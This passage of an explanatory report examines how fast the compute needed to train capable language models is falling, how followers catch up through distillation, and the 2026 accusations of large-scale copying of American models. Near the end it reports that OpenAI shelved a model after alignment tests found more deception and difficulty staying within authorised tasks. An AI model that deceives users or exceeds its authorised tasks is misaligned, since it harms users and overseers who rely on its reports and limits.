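A comparison of two models from the Chinese company Alibaba makes such rates easier to believe. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Seven and a half months later, Qwen3-30B-A3B did better with 7.8 × 10²³, an elevenfold reduction, or about 46-fold a year. However, the newer model reasons at length before answering, and it wrote about seven times as many tokens to complete the index. Scher estimates that running it through the tests cost around $38, compared with $3.40 for the older model.

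Anson Ho, a lead author of both earlier papers, reviewed this evidence in a 2026 newsletter for Epoch AI. Ho's best guess for all training, including the later stages, was tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. Ho called the evidence "pretty shoddy" and said the guess might change from day to day. Different methods all point to a rate of at least several-fold. A direct comparison also supports this, since OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 and does far better on a broad test of knowledge. From the scores of OpenAI's models on that test, Ho derived a rate of 2-fold to 5-fold a year.

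| Basis of the estimate | Yearly fall in training compute | Stated range | Time for a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text prediction, 2012–2023 | about 3× | about 2–5× | 4.2 years |
| 38 combined benchmarks | 6× | 1–50× | 2.6 years |
| Cheapest model at each score, 2023–2025 (median) | 16× | 2–200× | 1.7 years |
| The same (weighted average) | 57× | 2–200× | 1.1 years |
| Judgement from earlier estimates, 2026 | 10× | 2–50× | 2.0 years |

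### The dispute over the 60-fold figure

Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind and a co-author of the *Rosetta Stone* paper, objected to Scher's method in an online discussion of the post. The slopes were very uneven, at 30,000-fold a year for a score of 45 but only twofold for a score of 50. When Scher added models with less certain compute estimates, some slopes exceeded a billionfold. Shah thought that a method this sensitive could not support a strong conclusion, and suspected that the result was mostly due to two models, Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3. Both are widely believed to have used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so almost any later model would seem far more efficient by comparison.

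When Scher reran the analysis without the two models, the weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. Shah then withdrew the claim that those models were the main cause. Part of the problem remains, though. Grok 3 was the first model in the data to score 45, and about a week later Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with far less estimated compute. That difference is too large to come from a week of improvement in methods. Excluding the score level of 45 while keeping Scher's other weights would lower the weighted average to about 25-fold. The median is therefore the better summary, since the 60-fold figure in the post's title depends heavily on that one score level.

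Shah also pointed out that developers increasingly tune their models to do well on benchmarks, and that test questions leak into training data over time. Both would make newer models look more capable than they are. Scher accepted this as an important limitation. Some evidence suggests the effect is modest. Ho, Denain and colleagues compared benchmarks that leading companies report in their own announcements with benchmarks that they do not. Models' estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, equal to less than three months of progress at the frontier, and the difference was not statistically significant.

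Missing data are a harder problem. Companies rarely disclose the training compute of their proprietary models, so Scher had to leave many of them out. OpenAI's o1 probably reached Grok 3's level earlier, and plausibly with less compute. Including it would have made the estimated fall at that level less steep. Shah agreed that this was a weakness but expected missing models to make the estimate too low more often than too high.

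Scher and Shah disagreed more about reasoning models, which replace some training compute with inference compute. Scher thought this mattered little for catastrophic misuse, because running a model costs little compared with what a serious attacker can spend. One study put the cost of a successful software exploit at about $24. Shah replied that models are still far from being able to cause a catastrophe for so little money, and that the cost of inference does matter for economically useful tasks. Scher's measure is reasonable for judging who can train a model, but it leaves out a growing part of the cost of using one on a large scale.

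In the end, Scher and Shah disagreed less than they had seemed to. Shah agreed that threefold a year was too low for this kind of progress, and their forecasts for the following year were similar. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on 29 September 2025, took an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and scored 65.9 on the index. Scher predicted that by 29 September 2026 the least training compute needed to score 65 would be about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP. Shah predicted about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, a 12.7-fold fall from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, with an 80% interval from 6 × 10²² to 10²⁴. Training a model with 3 billion active weights on 17 trillion tokens would take about 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

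The forecast's date has passed, but the forecast cannot yet be scored. Shah had assumed that the index would behave predictably. Artificial Analysis has since made it much harder, so a score of 65 now indicates a far stronger model than it did in 2025. Scoring the forecast would require running the 2025 version of the index on the small models of 2026 and estimating the compute behind each one. Until then, the forecast is not evidence for either a fast or a slow rate.

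### Catch-up progress and frontier progress

In the simple model of falling costs, better methods shift the whole curve, so catch-up progress and frontier progress are equal. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues built this assumption into their main equation. Real models depart from this assumption, mostly in ways that make catch-up progress faster.

Distillation is the clearest case of a method that reduces the compute needed to match an existing model but doesn't help build a better one. Epoch AI describes an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the performance of Google's BERT language model with 3% of the training compute. The same limit applies at larger scales. If the largest model so far took 10²⁵ FLOP to train, distillation can produce a similar model with much less compute, but it cannot turn another 10²⁵ FLOP into abilities that no model has yet.

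Later developers also know that a goal is achievable, and often roughly how the leader achieved it. The first model to reach a given level of capability is often wasteful, because its developer was trying to get there early. Scher's method measures the fall from that first model, so if that model was wasteful, catching up looks faster.

Frontier progress is harder to measure because it requires a comparison with a model that nobody trained. To know how much improved methods contributed to the best model of 2025, a researcher would need to know how well 2023 methods would have done with 2025 compute. Researchers instead train small models with old and new methods and extrapolate to larger ones, or fit an equation to existing models.

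Mertens and colleagues estimated both kinds of progress from the same data. The compute needed for a modest test score fell fiftyfold, or nearly 8,000-fold once small developers are included, while the gain from shared methods was 7.5-fold. Using the 8,000-fold figure for the leaders' gain from shared methods would overstate it about a thousandfold. To measure progress among leading models, they compared Llama 2 70B, which scored 30.2%, with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 84.6%. They measured the improvement in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the score, because a percentage point is harder to gain near the ceiling. The total gain was 2.5. Extra compute contributed 2.9, shared methods 0.7 and company-specific advantages 0.3, while GPT-4.5's relatively poor efficiency for an OpenAI model subtracted 1.3.

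Probably the most common error in the debate about cheaper AI is quoting a catch-up rate as evidence about the frontier. Consider a company that trains one model a year with 10²⁶ FLOP. If frontier progress is threefold a year, next year's model will be as good as one trained with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP using today's methods. Applying Scher's 60-fold rate instead gives 6 × 10²⁷, and any forecast of transformative AI built on that number would come out far too early. Scher warned against this reading and wrote that the post was about catch-up progress only. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake of assuming that slow frontier progress means existing abilities will spread slowly.

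At the frontier, the best models gained about 0.55 units a year on the *Rosetta Stone* scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues estimate that better methods and data would have added about 0.3 with compute held fixed, which is over half the total and a much larger share than Mertens and colleagues found. Reasoning models probably explain part of the difference, since Mertens and colleagues excluded them and every model that set a record on the scale after October 2024 was a reasoning model. Anson Ho's tenfold guess draws on studies of both frontier and catch-up progress, but Ho defines progress as the fall in compute needed for the same capability, so it is safer to use the guess as a catch-up rate.

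### Gains that grow with scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, from November 2025, looked for the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain in language models' efficiency between 2012 and 2023 that the 2024 estimate implied. Gundlach and colleagues removed improvements from a small modern transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same error. Most of the improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains suggested a 21.7-fold advantage over the older LSTM (long short-term memory) network, which reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward, but the actual combined advantage was 7.9-fold. Even with generous allowances for better data and other changes they had not tested, they could account for less than a hundredfold gain.

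They then trained transformers and LSTMs of several sizes, with between 1.6 million and 29 million weights. In both cases the avoidable part of the error fell as a power of compute C, but at different speeds: roughly A·C^(−p) for transformers and B·C^(−q) for LSTMs, with p larger than q. Setting the two errors equal shows how many times more compute the LSTM needs:

gain = constant × C^(1 − q/p).

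The gain grows with C. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows by about 63% a year as leading developers increase their compute 4.1-fold a year. This implies an exponent of about 0.35, so every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the advantage by about 2.2.

They found one other change of this kind, the "Chinchilla" scaling law. Until 2022, many developers followed a rule that made models too large for the amount of text they trained on. Chinchilla corrected this, and it saves more compute for bigger models. For a training budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, typical of a notable model in 2023, they extrapolate a 352-fold gain from the move from LSTMs to early transformers, 3.7-fold from the Chinchilla correction, and about 2.6-fold from everything else. Multiplied together, these give about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year from 2012 to 2023. The two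 scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

The direction of the result is more believable than the exact total. The LSTM experiments stayed below about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the estimate for 2023 extends five orders of magnitude beyond them, an extrapolation that Anson Ho of Epoch AI called heroic. With an exponent of 0.35, the advantage grows about 54-fold over that range, but if the exponent were a quarter smaller or larger, it would grow about 20-fold or 145-fold. Better tuning might also have helped the LSTMs at larger sizes. The first part of the extrapolation has some independent support. At 2017 compute levels, it gives a 77-fold advantage, compared with 60-fold in the 2024 paper and 20-fold to 50-fold in another study.

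If this is right, much of what researchers measured as yearly progress came from growing budgets. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives an example in which everyone switches from LSTMs to transformers in 2018 and invents nothing more until 2025. If the transformer's advantage were ten times larger at 2025 scale than at 2018 scale, the older method would show an extra tenfold improvement in algorithms over those seven years, although no algorithm had changed.

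The measured rate of improvement depends heavily on the baseline. A series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts transformers appears to improve by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but relative to ordinary transformers its advantage stays at twofold, so its improvement rate is zero.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at a scale of just 10¹⁶ FLOP, algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold over the period, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law would give in ten years. This weakens the access effect for the poorest actors. It also means that a single invention cannot keep reducing the compute needed for a fixed ability. Once followers have adopted the transformer, they have all the savings it offers at that level of performance, and further savings must come from another source.

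At the frontier, better algorithms may not make up for a slowdown in compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates this with an extreme case, in which capability equals algorithmic quality A times training compute T, but only while A is smaller than T. Once A reaches T, capability stays at T² however good the algorithms become. The paper also offers a less restrictive explanation for the historical pattern. Researchers may have found methods that suit large scales because growing budgets made those methods worth looking for. With flat budgets, they might look for and find different ones.

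### Better data

Scale-dependent algorithms cannot explain all of the progress. Both Qwen models in Scher's comparison are transformers, and the newer one used far less compute. Ho also compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years later. Tenfold yearly progress would make V3's methods about a million times more efficient than GPT-2's, but their designs hardly differ enough to explain a gain that large.

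Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that most of what researchers call algorithmic progress comes from better training data. Developers used to train on lightly cleaned web pages. They now filter the pages heavily, choose the mix of subjects carefully, pay experts to write examples and generate large amounts of text with existing models. Their spending suggests they think this works. Epoch AI notes that Surge AI, which supplies such data, had revenue of over $1 billion, and that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data.

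Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the idea directly. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text. They trained small models on combinations of the two, such as a 2019 recipe with 2025 data or the reverse, and compared the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data reduced the compute needed for the same performance 12-fold, and six years of better model design reduced it 3.7-fold. Together they improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, the lowest rate among these studies. That is about 15-fold over six years, much less than the 44-fold that multiplying the separate savings would give.

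These models were tiny, and the result may not carry over to large ones. Patel and Han suggest that a small model benefits more from careful filtering because its capacity is limited, while a large one may do better with more text of lower average quality. They also argue that better model designs mattered mainly because they made huge training runs possible, by preventing failures and memory problems that do not arise in small experiments. Their comparison does not measure this benefit. They also did not test training on text written by AI models, which is probably one of the main ways followers catch up.

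Who benefits from better data depends on where it comes from. Anyone can download a well-filtered public collection, so it lowers costs for small developers too. Data that a company buys from experts helps mainly that company, at least until others train on its model's answers. Synthetic data from a stronger model lets followers advance quickly, but someone must first build that model. Filtering also has a limit, because most of the collections that Patel and Han compared are selections from the same archive of web pages, and developers can't keep selecting from it indefinitely.

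Better data can still improve the best models. Ho observes that these models improved over the year before the newsletter without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do. If so, slower growth in compute would slow AI progress less than Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest.

### From operations to dollars

The programmer Andrej Karpathy's nanochat, a small open project for training a chatbot, allows a rare comparison in dollars. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2 in 2019. Seven years later, a nanochat model matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, a fall of about 600-fold, or 2.5-fold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* roughly divides this into 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from software that runs faster on its chips,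 and 8-fold from better data. These factors are guesses, but the total comes from the actual costs, and 2.5-fold a year is far below a 16-fold yearly rate. However, GPT-2's level of capability is old and easy to reach, and Scher's data come from a period when developers had much stronger models to learn from.

The same essay gives reasons to doubt Amodei's fourfold annual rate. Over seven years it would compound to about 16,000-fold, and the author, who admits having no experience training language models, finds far less improvement than that in published methods. The essay suggests that some gains are counted twice. When a company buys more chips, the connections between them often become a bottleneck, and engineers then work to restore the lost efficiency. Someone inside the company may record that as a 1.5-fold improvement in methods, but to an outsider the company has bought more compute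 and uses it about as efficiently as before. Amodei may also have included gains from hardware or private data, so his guess could be right about cost but too high for algorithms.

AI tools now help with this kind of work, but public results show no clear acceleration yet. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examines contests to train a small language model or image classifier as fast as possible. Language models contributed to some of the recent records, but the records have kept falling at about the same pace. METR found this somewhat puzzling, since other researchers had reported easy gains from AI on similar problems. The pace could be different in private work at the leading companies.

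The cost of running a model may be falling more slowly than the cost of training one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses an estimate that the inference compute needed for a fixed score on graduate-level science questions has fallen about 3.2-fold a year. The estimate is based on the prices of open-weight models and adjusted for cheaper hardware. Because the data cover few models over a short period, Tadepalli combined it with three estimates for training and got about 2.5-fold, with a range of roughly 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold.

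## Whether competitors who copy a model change the trajectory

When a company matches last year's best model at a tenth of the cost, the best model in the world is no better than before. This is the core of the argument that copying leaves the date of transformative AI unchanged. If A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on are the abilities of each developer's best model, then

frontier = max(A₁, A₂, A₃, …).

When a competitor improves its model by copying the leader's, the most capable model does not become more capable. If transformative AI arrives when the most capable model reaches some threshold, the number of competitors close behind the leader does not change the arrival date.

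The way followers catch up strengthens the argument. A follower can train on a leader's outputs only after the leader has built the model, and it can reproduce a method only after somebody has shown that it works. A company that relies on these shortcuts may get very close to the leader, but then it has nothing left to copy. Researchers at leading American companies took a similar view of DeepSeek. One told the journalist Lovely that its results were within the range expected from ordinary improvement in algorithms.

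The argument fails if a follower overtakes the leader, or if followers change how fast the leader progresses. To overtake the leader, a follower would have to make up for having much less compute.

### A tenth of the compute

In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) combined, and OpenAI spent even more. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines three ways a company could compete despite such a gap: inventing better methods faster than the leaders, reproducing the leaders' innovations, and using the leaders' models to improve its own. Each narrows the gap only if it helps the smaller company more than the leaders, since a method that doubles everyone's efficiency leaves a tenfold gap unchanged.

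A rough calculation shows how large the benefit would have to be. Suppose the leaders' compute grows fourfold a year and their methods improve threefold, so that their effective compute grows twelvefold. A follower always has a tenth as much compute but uses it e times as efficiently. It then trails by

lag = ln(10/e) / ln 12 years.

With no advantage in efficiency (e = 1), the follower is about 11 months behind. A threefold advantage reduces the lag to 6 months and a fivefold advantage to 3, but the follower catches up only with a tenfold one. The growth rates are assumptions, but the formula shows how a steady gap in compute can produce a steady gap in ability. Epoch AI tentatively uses this to explain why Chinese companies' models have not fallen much further behind, since the companies' total compute probably hasn't either.

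### Inventing better methods

Scarcity can encourage companies to invent new methods. DeepSeek, for example, was short of chips when it developed its compressed key-value cache and its group-based reinforcement learning. A small company can also risk trying an unusual design, because its failed training runs cost far less than OpenAI's.

Epoch AI nevertheless expects the richer companies to invent more. Most of an AI company's compute goes to experiments, including tests of whether an idea still works at larger scale, so a company with little compute can test fewer ideas. Some inventions, such as the transformer, also save more compute at larger scale. Rich companies can also outbid others for researchers. Junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek, and still earn about twice as much after adjusting for the cost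 of living.

The record mostly supports this view. Google and OpenAI developed modern transformer language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. But the list is short, and these inventions did not necessarily require huge amounts of compute. The companies may have made them because they employed the right people.

### Reproducing innovations

A competitor may be able to match a leading model without the leader's paper if it knows that the result is possible and roughly how it was achieved. For example, a small academic team produced RoseTTAFold, a program similar to Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, within seven months of AlphaFold 2's release. Both programs predict the three-dimensional shape of proteins. The team knew AlphaFold 2's general design but not its exact architecture, the measure of error used in training or several training techniques. DeepMind published those details on 15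 July 2021, the same day that RoseTTAFold's paper appeared.

The copy, RoseTTAFold, performed well but not as well as AlphaFold 2. On a measure of how closely the predicted shapes matched the real ones, RoseTTAFold averaged 80.3% and AlphaFold 2 averaged 90.2%, according to Epoch AI's reading of a published graph. But RoseTTAFold used roughly half as much training compute. Nobody knows how well it would have done with as much compute as AlphaFold 2, so the comparison doesn't show which method was more efficient, although Epoch AI guesses that it was AlphaFold 2.

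Reasoning models spread even faster. Several companies followed OpenAI's o1 within months, sometimes with much less compute. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train in total and makes a speculative guess of 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. If the guess is right, R1 scored about the same as o1 on some tests with a tenth of the training compute. But o1 was an early reasoning model, and first versions tend to be inefficient.

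A follower that knew exactly how a leader trained its model would still be behind, because it would have to train its own. If that took three months, the leaders' effective compute would grow another 1.9-fold in that time at the growth rates above. Followers also don't seem to have such complete knowledge. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs, which they would have little reason to do if they could copy a finished method.

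Leading companies also pick up innovations from others by reading academic papers, studying open-weight models and hiring researchers from smaller rivals. They can copy each other too, probably faster than anyone else can. Epoch AI repeats a rumour that Anthropic reproduced o1's method about two weeks after OpenAI announced it.

### How distillation works

Originally, distillation meant training a small "student" model to match the full range of a larger "teacher" model's predictions. Suppose the teacher gives the next word a 60% chance of being "doctor", 30% "nurse" and 10% "surgeon". If p(x) is the probability that the teacher gives to a word x and q(x) is the student's, training reduces the difference

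D = Σ p(x) ln[p(x)/q(x)],

which is zero when the two models agree on every word. The student learns from each example that "nurse" was a reasonable alternative, even if the teacher wrote "doctor".

A competitor that uses a commercial model over the internet usually sees only the words the model wrote. It can still train a student model to imitate them, and people now call this distillation too, but each word carries less information than the model's probabilities for every possible next word.

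*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the American security think tank CNAS, describes four other uses of a strong model: creating practice tasks and answers, revealing chains of thought, cleaning training data, and grading another model's work. Grading is the hardest to reconcile with the argument that copying changes nothing. A model that only imitates another will struggle to surpass it. But judging a solution is often easier than finding one, so a model that learns by trial and error could in principle become better than the model that grades it.

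DeepSeek provided some of the best public evidence on imitation when it trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on the roughly 800,000 samples it had prepared for R1. Epoch AI collected the results:

| Model | Active weights | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH (school competition problems) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
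| Distilled Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

How much a small model learns from a larger one varies greatly by subject. The smallest student has about a twenty-fifth of R1's active weights and still solves most MATH problems, but it learned rather little on GPQA, where guessing among four answers would score 25%. The 14-billion-weight student matches DeepSeek's much larger V3 on GPQA and easily beats it on the AIME.

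The table can make distillation look cheaper than it was. The 32-billion-weight student has nearly as many active weights as R1, and Alibaba had already trained it on about 18 trillion tokens. That took roughly 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly more than V3's 3.3 × 10²⁴. For that student, distillation replaced the reasoning stage, which had cost DeepSeek less than $300,000, but saved nothing on the expensive stage before it. Distillation saves more with the smaller students, which reach scores that normally require a larger model.

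### Why distillation narrows the gap without closing it

Epoch AI finds that distillation reduces the pre-training compute needed for a given score several-fold on GPQA and a hundredfold or more on MATH. A company that wanted only a model that solves school mathematics could therefore easily overcome a tenfold compute gap. Competing with the best general models requires much broader ability, and the gains from distillation look smaller there.

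The Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth as many training tokens. Distillation was only part of its method, so it could account for at most that sixfold reduction. OpenAI's "mini" models are probably several times smaller than the models it distils them from, and people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. But the small models do noticeably worse on tests that require a lot of factual knowledge.

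Epoch AI concludes that distillation probably reduces the resources needed several-fold across a broad range of abilities, but not tenfold. It calls its evidence shoddy, and the examples do measure different things, since Olmo 3 needed less training text while the mini models needed fewer weights. By the formula above, a threefold to fivefold advantage would leave a follower three to six months behind.

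Several other things keep the advantage from growing much further. Skill at long tasks, such as operating software tools, seems to require large-scale trial and error, which imitation does not replace. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that works on AI safety, notes that a student model's ability depends partly on how much compute the copier has to train it. Leading companies can also keep their best models to themselves or offer them only to selected customers. Copying also yields smaller gains as the student's ability approaches that of the model it imitates.

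### The accusations of 2026

American companies and officials made increasingly detailed accusations of large-scale copying during 2026. In February, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American models (Liu, 2026, *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*). According to excerpts in Just Security, OpenAI said DeepSeek employees had written programs to collect model outputs and disguised their requests by sending them through other companies. DeepSeek had not commented publicly when Liu wrote.

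Later that month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic said it had identified the three companies from internet addresses, shared infrastructure and account data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. In June, according to Ofonagoro's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026), Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of collecting 28 million responses.

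Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI suggests that an exchange may contain around 10,000 tokens. On that assumption, the amounts compare as follows with the roughly 4 billion tokens that DeepSeek used to distil R1:

| Accused company | Alleged exchanges | Approximate tokens | Multiple of the R1 distillation data |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 billion | 0.4 |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 34 billion | 9 |
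| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 billion | 33 |
| Alibaba | 28 million | 280 billion | 70 |

CNAS argues that even a third of what the first three companies took would exceed R1's fine-tuning data by orders of magnitude. But the companies took unequal shares, and DeepSeek's was small, though Anthropic could count only the traffic it detected on its own models. The amounts MiniMax and Alibaba took could have mattered a great deal. Anthropic also reported that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

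The dispute became fiercer in July, when Moonshot released Kimi K3, the largest open-weight language model so far. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3, according to NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI*. Kratsios did not publish the information, and outside researchers complained about the lack of evidence (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

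Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. K3's training data therefore probably included text from Claude, but the finding does not show how much, which Claude model wrote it or how Moonshot obtained it. Some of it could have come from the web, which contains many answers from commercial chatbots.

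Moonshot denied that K3 was a copy. *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026) reports that Huang Zhenxin, who heads Moonshot's corporate business, credited the company's own architecture and training methods. The article also reports that Dean Ball of OpenAI, a harsh critic of K3's release, accepted that distillation could not explain its performance. Because Ball works for a competitor, his admission is probably stronger evidence than Moonshot's denial.

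In September, three American agencies, including the National Security Agency and the FBI, issued a joint advisory naming six Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies said that distillation is central to how these companies build models and that DeepSeek's famous training cost excluded the cost of data obtained this way. None of the six answered The Next Web's requests for comment. China's Ministry of Commerce said the accusations had no factual or legal basis and called distillation a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

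*OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that at the end of the month OpenAI accused Moonshot of trying to extract its models' hidden reasoning. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* raises the possibility that Moonshot used the results to train K3. They are unlikely to have contributed much, because K3 came out on 16 July, and OpenAI says the campaign began on 1 July and peaked on 24 and 25 July. Even the peak involved only about 16,000 requests. At 10,000 tokens each, that would be 160 million tokens, a twenty-fifth of the R1 distillation data. The campaign may have been meant for a later model.

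Courts have not tested any of this. A Chinese compliance specialist explained in Caixin's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026) that American companies have lobbied instead of suing because neither country's law offers a clear basis for a claim. Both sides also have an interest in the answer. Anthropic used its accusations to argue for export controls, and Chinese companies want credit for their own research.

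Measuring how much the copying helped would be hard even if everyone cooperated. CNAS explains that someone would have to train the same model twice, once with the distilled data and once without, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Test scores are also ambiguous. Chinese models come closer to American ones in coding than in abstract puzzles, which may be because coding skill is easier to extract or because Chinese companies concentrate on what customers will pay for.

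The harshest version of the accusations gives less reason to worry that copying will bring transformative AI sooner. If Chinese companies depend on American models for most of their progress, they cannot get far ahead of them. The White House similarly said in an April memo, quoted by Asia Times, that models built this way do not reach the full performance of the original. If Moonshot is telling the truth about its own inventions, followers are more likely to affect the frontier.

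### Overtaking and returning the favour

K3 did overtake the leaders at one task, front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website or app that users see. In blind comparisons, developers preferred it to every leading American model, including Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). K3 therefore advanced the best available ability at that task, although Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol remained ahead in overall performance. Within days, demand for K3 was using up so much of Moonshot's compute that the company had to stop accepting new subscribers.

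Overtaking the leaders in every area looks much harder. Tang Jie, Z.ai's founder, has suggested that the gap between Chinese and American AI may be widening, yet in June 2026 he said his company could match Fable before the first quarter of 2027. Even if he is right, Z.ai would be matching a model Anthropic had released months earlier. Epoch AI cannot rule out a follower making a breakthrough as important as reasoning models. But it expects AI to speed up research in the next few years, which would favour companies that can run the most copies of the best models.

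A company that trails the leaders can still speed up progress at the frontier if it publishes a method that they adopt. Moonshot says that changes to architecture and training made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as its predecessor, K2, and that it has published its core techniques. If a leading company got the full 2.5-fold improvement, and its methods normally improve threefold a year, it would save about ten months of work on methods. The real gain is probably much smaller, because the comparison is with Moonshot's own earlier model and the leaders may already have equally good techniques.

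As with R1, the leading companies publish too little for outsiders to tell whether they learned anything. This reply to the counterargument has less direct evidence for or against it than the others. It is still plausible, because a leader can adopt a published idea for almost nothing and apply it with ten times the compute.

### The lead as time for safety

Developers with a lead have time to test a model or fix its faults without losing first place. If American companies are together eight months ahead of everyone else, they could spend up to eight months on such work, but only four if copying halves their lead. CNAS thinks distillation makes China "an even faster follower", and Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that leading Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind in mid-2026.

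A shorter lead would matter even if copying had no effect on the date of transformative AI, because the leaders would reach it with less preparation. But this assumes the leaders would use their lead for safety, and they also compete with each other. If OpenAI paused alone, Anthropic or Google, its closest rivals, could pass it long before a Chinese company did. Chinese followers therefore mainly limit how long all the leading companies could pause together, whether by agreement or because their government required it.

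### Pressure to race

Followers can speed up frontier progress by scaring the leaders into moving faster. Lovely interpreted OpenAI's quick release of a small version of o3 after R1 as a sign that the company felt threatened. But OpenAI had already demonstrated o3, so R1 may have brought the release forward without speeding up the research.

Z.ai's GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, became part of a policy debate while the American government was restricting Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and OpenAI had delayed the public release of GPT-5.6. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, said GLM-5.2 was as good as the models Anthropic and OpenAI currently offered. He argued, "We cannot afford to do things that slow our companies down" (quoted in Geo News, 2026). The government lifted the restrictions the following week.

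That sequence shows how a copy can create pressure without reaching the frontier, but it does not show that GLM-5.2 changed the government's mind. Sacks compared GLM-5.2 with the models people could use, while stronger American models were waiting for release. He described it as slightly worse than Anthropic's Opus 4.8, and it ranked fifth on a broad index of ability. Some experts told Geo News that the restrictions had increased demand for GLM-5.2, so caution had a commercial cost.

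OpenAI's conduct that autumn is evidence against an unstoppable race. In September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, even though K3 had already been available for two months. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, quoted OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The problems reportedly included more deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks.

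OpenAI gave up fairly little by shelving the release. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers waited about a month longer than planned. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to shelve the earlier model, because a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a worse product. And a company that shelves a release can still train the next model or use the current one in its own research.

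The two cases also involve different kinds of restraint. OpenAI delayed one model for a month at its own expense, despite competition. A longer pause would probably require a government to hold back all the leading American companies at once, which is the kind of measure Sacks argued against. A capable Chinese copy makes his argument more persuasive, even if it does nothing to advance the best model in the world.

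## What AI companies did with the savings after DeepSeek

On 27 January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1, Nvidia's shares closed 16.86% lower. This erased $589 billion of its market value, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then, according to *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025). Other chipmakers' shares fell by at least 10%, as Nusca reported in *DeepSeek what it means for tech stocks, AI startups* (2025). Many investors had concluded that if DeepSeek could train a strong model on about 2,000 second-rate chips, AI companies would need far fewer chips than they had planned to buy.

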